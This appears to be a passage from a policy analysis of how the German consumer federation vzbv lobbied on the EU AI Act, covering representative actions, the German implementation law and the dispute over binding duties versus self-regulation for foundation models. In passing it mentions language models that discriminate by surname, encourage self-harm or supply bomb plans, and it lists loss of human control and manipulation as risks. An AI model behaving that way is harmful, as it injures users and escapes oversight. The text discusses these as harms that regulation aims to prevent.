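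Parliament's fundamental rights impact assessment was meant to bring in affected people earlier. Deployers would have had to work out which groups a system might harm and how to reduce the risk, and to involve representatives of those groups. vzbv insisted that these representatives include independent consumer organisations as well as public consumer protection agencies. Groups like vzbv would then have had a say before a bank started using a new system, when it is easier to change.

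Article 27 of the final Act narrows the assessment duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Credit scoring and insurance are the two most important consumer uses on the list. But the involvement of affected groups has moved to a recital, which says only that deployers could consult them where appropriate, so a bank can do the assessment without talking to anyone outside.

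### Representative actions

vzbv had more success with representative actions. It argued in both papers that the EU should add the AI Act to the list of laws that permit them, Annex I of the Representative Actions Directive. Individuals, it said, are often deterred by the cost and length of court proceedings. Lawsuits by consumer organisations also relieve the authorities, which can then concentrate on the most important cases.

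Its main example was the Volkswagen settlement, which shows that vzbv could handle a very large case and obtain substantial compensation for consumers. But the Volkswagen owners had similar complaints about the same manipulated engines, so a few common questions mattered to all of them. People treated unfairly by a scoring program may each have a different complaint, and most will not know that it happened. The AI cases most like Volkswagen are those in which a company treats all its customers alike, for example by never telling them that it uses a high-risk system or by refusing every request for an explanation.

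Parliament included vzbv's demand in its text, and Article 110 of the final Act puts it into effect. vzbv can therefore enforce the Act in court without waiting for an authority to act, at least under EU law.

### The same demands in Berlin

Each member state had to set up its own supervision, so vzbv took its demands to Berlin once the EU had settled the text. Its Lobbyregister entry, *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024), lists five papers sent to members of the Bundestag and to ministries between April and October 2024. In *AI-Act Verbraucher:innen bei der Umsetzung berücksichtigen* (2024), vzbv asked for a single office for complaints and an independent advisory council. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz warned of infringement proceedings when he submitted the Bundesregierung's bill (2026) in February 2026. The Bundestag's adopted text (2026)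 is dated 11 June. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD had voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens had voted against it, and the Left had abstained.

The law does include the complaints office, which is at the Bundesnetzagentur, Müller's agency. The government had deleted a requirement that the complaints system be easy to use. Miika Blinn (2026) asked the Bundestag to restore it in vzbv's updated *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, and the Bundestag did (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). vzbv also wanted all communication to go through the same portal even after another authority took over a case, but the Bundestag did not add this. The gap affects the main consumer cases, because the financial regulator BaFin supervises the AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. A rejected borrower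 can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which will pass the complaint to BaFin and tell the borrower it has done so.

vzbv did not get its advisory council. In 2024 it had wanted a balance between commercial and other interests, and by 2026 it was proposing sixteen members, eight from civil society and only four from business associations. The law merely requires "appropriate, transparent and regular" involvement of civil society, unions, business and researchers, and the Bundestag's digital committee plans to consult such groups twice a year. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted down a Green motion that included an independent council. The Bundestag also did not add the AI Act to the consumer laws listed in Germany's Injunctions Act, as Blinn had requested. That list is not exhaustive, so vzbv can probably still seek injunctions, but it may first have to convince a court that the provision in question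 protects consumers. Staffing may matter more than any of this: the government cut the planned posts for AI supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur from 129 to 43.

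## Why did vzbv want binding duties for foundation models when Berlin backed self-regulation?

By 2023 a bank could offer its customers a chatbot that a software company had built on a large language model from a third firm, such as OpenAI. vzbv's 2021 paper, like the Commission's draft, had no section on such general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, both vzbv and the lawmakers had to address these models and decide how to divide responsibility for a misleading answer among the bank, the software company and the model's developer.

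vzbv wanted the law to bind the developer too. When Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, vzbv published a statement by its executive director, Ramona Pop, who welcomed the rules for foundation models because applications such as ChatGPT "pose a high risk of misleading consumers". Pop called on the Council to accept them. Five months later Germany proposed self-regulation instead. vzbv's detailed recommendations date from July, before that proposal, so the conflict has to be read from the two positions.

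### Inherited flaws

In July vzbv divided the risks of foundation models according to who can deal with them. Some arise only when a deployer uses a model in a particular context, and vzbv left these to the deployer. Others are in the model itself, and vzbv argued that the developer is best placed to address these and is often the only one who can. It also argued that if the developer doesn't, every product built on the model will inherit the flaws.

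Suppose a language model has learned to associate certain surnames with fraud. A bank's chatbot, an insurer's claims assistant and a landlord's email filter built on it may all treat people with those names worse. Each company can add filters or train the model further, but none can inspect the original training data, and each has to discover the problem for itself. One correction by the developer would help them all. This is a good argument for binding developers, though it applies less to flaws that deployers can easily see and filter out.

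vzbv supported the duties in Article 28b of Parliament's text. Developers of foundation models would have had to

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks,
- control the quality of their training data,
- achieve adequate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how easily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and
- meet further duties of care and transparency if the model generated text, images or sound.

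vzbv justified the extra duties for generative AI with a long list of harms, among them emotional dependence, fraud, deepfakes and discrimination.

vzbv also wanted independent experts to take part in the risk assessment, and asked the authorities to define independence strictly enough to exclude anyone with industry ties. Parliament's wording was weaker than vzbv's summary of it. Developers were to use "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", which made involving experts optional. vzbv quoted the phrase without objecting to "such as", although it contested single words elsewhere in the same paper.

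vzbv objected to Parliament's definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale". It warned that future models might need less but better data and would then fall outside the definition. The phrase also left out other factors, such as the number of a model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

The Council instead wanted general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses to meet high-risk requirements, but it exempted providers that excluded such uses "in good faith" in their instructions. vzbv considered this a large loophole, arguing that no provider could truthfully claim good faith. The Council's text also made the exclusion invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If vzbv was right about good faith, most exclusions would have failed under that text, but an authority would first have had to show what the provider had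 reason to expect.

vzbv preferred Parliament's rule that a company takes on the duties for high-risk AI if it modifies a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A software company that turned a language model into a credit-scoring program would then answer for the program. This was easier on the original developer than the Council's approach. Without Article 28b, the developer would have had few duties of its own, so vzbv's position depended heavily on that article.

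### From open review to joint paper

The German government was still undecided that summer. In August the Bundesregierung (2023) told the Left party's members of parliament that it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk systems. The Act classified systems by their purpose, and a foundation model has no specific purpose. The government also rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI. It wanted any new requirements to be proportionate and workable along the value chain, and not to discourage developers in Europe. For the risks of foundation models, it pointed to the Council's rules on general-purpose systems and said its review was continuing.

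This was still compatible with vzbv's position. Neither vzbv nor Parliament had asked for foundation models to count as high-risk, since Article 28b was a separate set of duties. The Left did ask for high-risk status, in a motion that the Bundestag's digital committee debated on 8 November. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), all the other parties voted against the motion, but the three governing parties wanted different things. Tabea Rößner of the Greens called for a balanced, flexible solution and supported the risk-based proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament. Parsa Marvi of the SPD wanted the Act to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP feared that high-risk status would drive development out of Europe, and thought a new G7 code of conduct was more important. Anna Christmann,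 speaking for the economy ministry, thought technical standards were more suitable than the Act for some of the points under negotiation.

Two days later the trilogue stalled. According to Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Germany, France and Italy had refused a tiered approach that would have imposed stricter duties on the most powerful models than on the rest. Reuters made the three governments' alternative public in *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023).

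In their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, which developers would have to provide for each foundation model. The card would contain the information needed to understand how the model worked, its capabilities and its limits, in line with developers' own best practice. The governments' examples were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The codes could also draw on principles the G7 was developing.

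A governance body could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and the authority would make suspected violations public. At first there would be no sanctions. A system of sanctions could follow only if

1. an observation period had passed, whose length the governments left open,
2. developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct this, and
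3. someone had analysed the failures and assessed the impact of possible remedies.

Even then the EU would probably have had to amend the Act before it could fine anyone.

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, called the paper a U-turn. For Germany, that is a fair description of its position on foundation models. In August the government had described the debate as largely between the Council's rules and Parliament's, both binding, and its answer on foundation models did not mention self-regulation. The joint paper still accepted regulation of general-purpose AI systems, so Berlin was willing to have ChatGPT itself regulated, but not the model underneath it. Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an association of German-speaking authors and translators, attributed the new course to the digital and economy ministries, based on press reports. The ministry responsible for consumer protection, which funded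 vzbv, was not one of them.

### Is the risk in the model or in its use?

The three governments opposed regulating models directly mainly because they believed the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology itself. In slides on the dispute, the law professor Schwartmann (2023) compared this to the manufacturer of a hammer not being responsible if somebody uses it as a murder weapon. The comparison works for misuse, but less well for flaws that applications inherit from a model. A model that has learned a bias against certain surnames is more like a hammer whose head flies off, for which the manufacturer is responsible.

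The model cards are also hard to reconcile with the governments' argument. Developers can study a model for bias and red-team it before anyone builds an application on it. If such tests are worth reporting, some of the risk must already be in the model.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the digital industry association Bitkom supported the joint paper on more practical grounds, arguing that developers can neither foresee nor fully prevent all the effects of the applications that others build. But the duty vzbv supported covered only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which it took to mean the most obvious and relevant ones. Its examples were language models that provide plans for bombs or encourage suicide, both dangers that developers already knew about in 2023.

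vzbv's reply answers the complaint about unforeseeable uses, but it leaves two difficulties. One is that almost anything looks foreseeable after it has happened, so a developer could not be sure in advance how much testing was enough. Bitkom had reason to worry about this, and it pointed to legal uncertainties that remained five years after the GDPR took effect. The other is that vzbv wrote of "precluding" such answers. No developer can guarantee that, and Schwartmann's slides list the impossibility of training out every legal violation among the arguments against regulation. Parliament's text asked developers only to reduce risks and to document those that remained, which was more realistic than vzbv's explanation of it.

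The two sides differed most over what should follow from a bad test result. Under the joint paper, a developer who found that a model discriminated would have met the mandatory requirement by disclosing this on the model card, whereas Article 28b would have required the developer to address the discrimination. The disclosure would help a software company choose between models, but the bank's customer would never see it and could do little with it.

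Self-regulation would also not have given anyone much power over an unwilling developer. At a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing on 7 December, one expert recalled that Elon Musk had taken Twitter out of a voluntary scheme when it no longer suited him, and said nobody could do anything about it. Table.Media (2023) reported that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed taking foundation models out of the Act, because they expected the resulting legal uncertainty to unsettle citizens and companies. In a message to fellow internet researchers, Bareis promoted a petition that went further than vzbv, calling foundation models high-risk and demanding regulation before they entered society.

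### Protecting European developers

Berlin's other motive was industrial policy. The joint paper said that European companies should be able to emerge in a global race and that unnecessary burdens would hold them back. Two start-ups, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, were then the best-known European developers of large language models. vzbv's section on foundation models does not discuss what the duties would cost such companies. This omission is the section's weakest point, since testing and documentation are a greater burden for a start-up than for Google.

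The three governments also rejected a compromise that would have put the heavier duties only on the largest developers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big, mostly American ones. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier system. The fear about trust is plausible, but it weakens the complaint about burdens. If customers trust unregulated providers less, binding rules may be worth some of their cost to a small developer.

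German business groups did not all back the government. DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, wanted a moderate approach that neither released model developers from all responsibility nor overregulated the start of the value chain, and it insisted that the G7 code must not replace transparency duties for foundation models. Many of the chambers' members presumably buy AI rather than develop it, and would have had to deal with any flaws that developers left in. In its statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, welcomed attempts to reconcile the joint paper with Parliament's position, though the association is sometimes counted among Berlin's supporters.

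### The compromise

Parliament rejected the joint paper. Its negotiators cancelled a meeting on 20 November, and Table.Media wrote that there was no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules. Blocking a law in the Council normally takes at least four governments, so the three could not have stopped the Act alone. But they represented nearly half the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to join them.

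Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed a compromise on 28 November, and the negotiators agreed on binding rules on the night of 8 December. Bitkom (2023) complained that the deal went too far on generative AI and would hamper European companies. BEUC, vzbv's European federation, took the opposite view, calling the result "underwhelming" in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). The German AI Association welcomed the agreement but wanted to see the text. Digital minister Volker Wissing told the Bundestag (2023) that his ministry was developing test standards for a voluntary AI quality seal. Germany nevertheless approved the Act, as the SPD parliamentary group announced with relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024).

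The final Act speaks of general-purpose AI models instead of foundation models. Articles 51 to 56 combine binding duties with a code that companies may choose to follow:

| Element of the final Act | Whose position it resembles |
|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models: technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | vzbv's, because they are binding; the content is close to Berlin's model cards |
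| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content (Article 53) | Parliament's duties for generative AI, which vzbv supported |
| Stricter duties for models with systemic risk: testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity (Article 55) | vzbv's in content, but for far fewer models |
| Two tiers of models (Article 51) | Neither; Berlin opposed tiers and Article 28b had none |
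| Codes of practice as a way to show compliance (Article 56) | Berlin's in form |
| Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | vzbv's, although they started a year after the duties |

The final definition of a general-purpose model is close to what vzbv wanted. It depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and training on large amounts of data is now only an example.

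The line between the tiers is open to the same objection that vzbv had made to "broad data at scale". Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but a more efficient model may be just as capable and stay below that threshold. Bitkom, on the other side of the debate, had also argued that a model's size is not a measure of its risk. The Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models below it, so the law is less rigid than it would be with a fixed threshold alone.

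The tiers matter more to consumers than the definition. Developers of most models have only documentation, information and copyright duties, and Article 53 does not require them to reduce the risk of discrimination or harmful advice. The Act's rules for models offer little protection if a small model encourages users to harm themselves, though the rules for the finished product and general liability law may help. vzbv had wanted developers of all foundation models to address such risks.

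### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, similar to the model card that Berlin had in mind.

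The code differs from the joint paper in that companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act and have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Meta declined to sign, and Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under pure self-regulation, neither would have had any further obligations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that mandatory self-regulation might have been expected to protect.

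vzbv's demand for independent experts partly reappeared in the safety chapter. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. This is firmer than Parliament's "such as", but it is part of a voluntary code. The chapter also names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means influencing large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions. A lonely user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, one of the harms on vzbv's list, does not obviously fit any of the four, although signatories must look for other systemic risks as well.

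The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. This year without fines resembled the observation period in the joint paper, except that the penalties were already in the law and needed no further decision. As of late 2026, the Commission has had its full powers for only a few months. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

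Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain to the Commission about its developer, much as the three governments had suggested. Consumers and their organisations have no equivalent right. vzbv could try a representative action, but it would have to build its case largely without the technical documentation, which developers must give to the authorities but not to the public.
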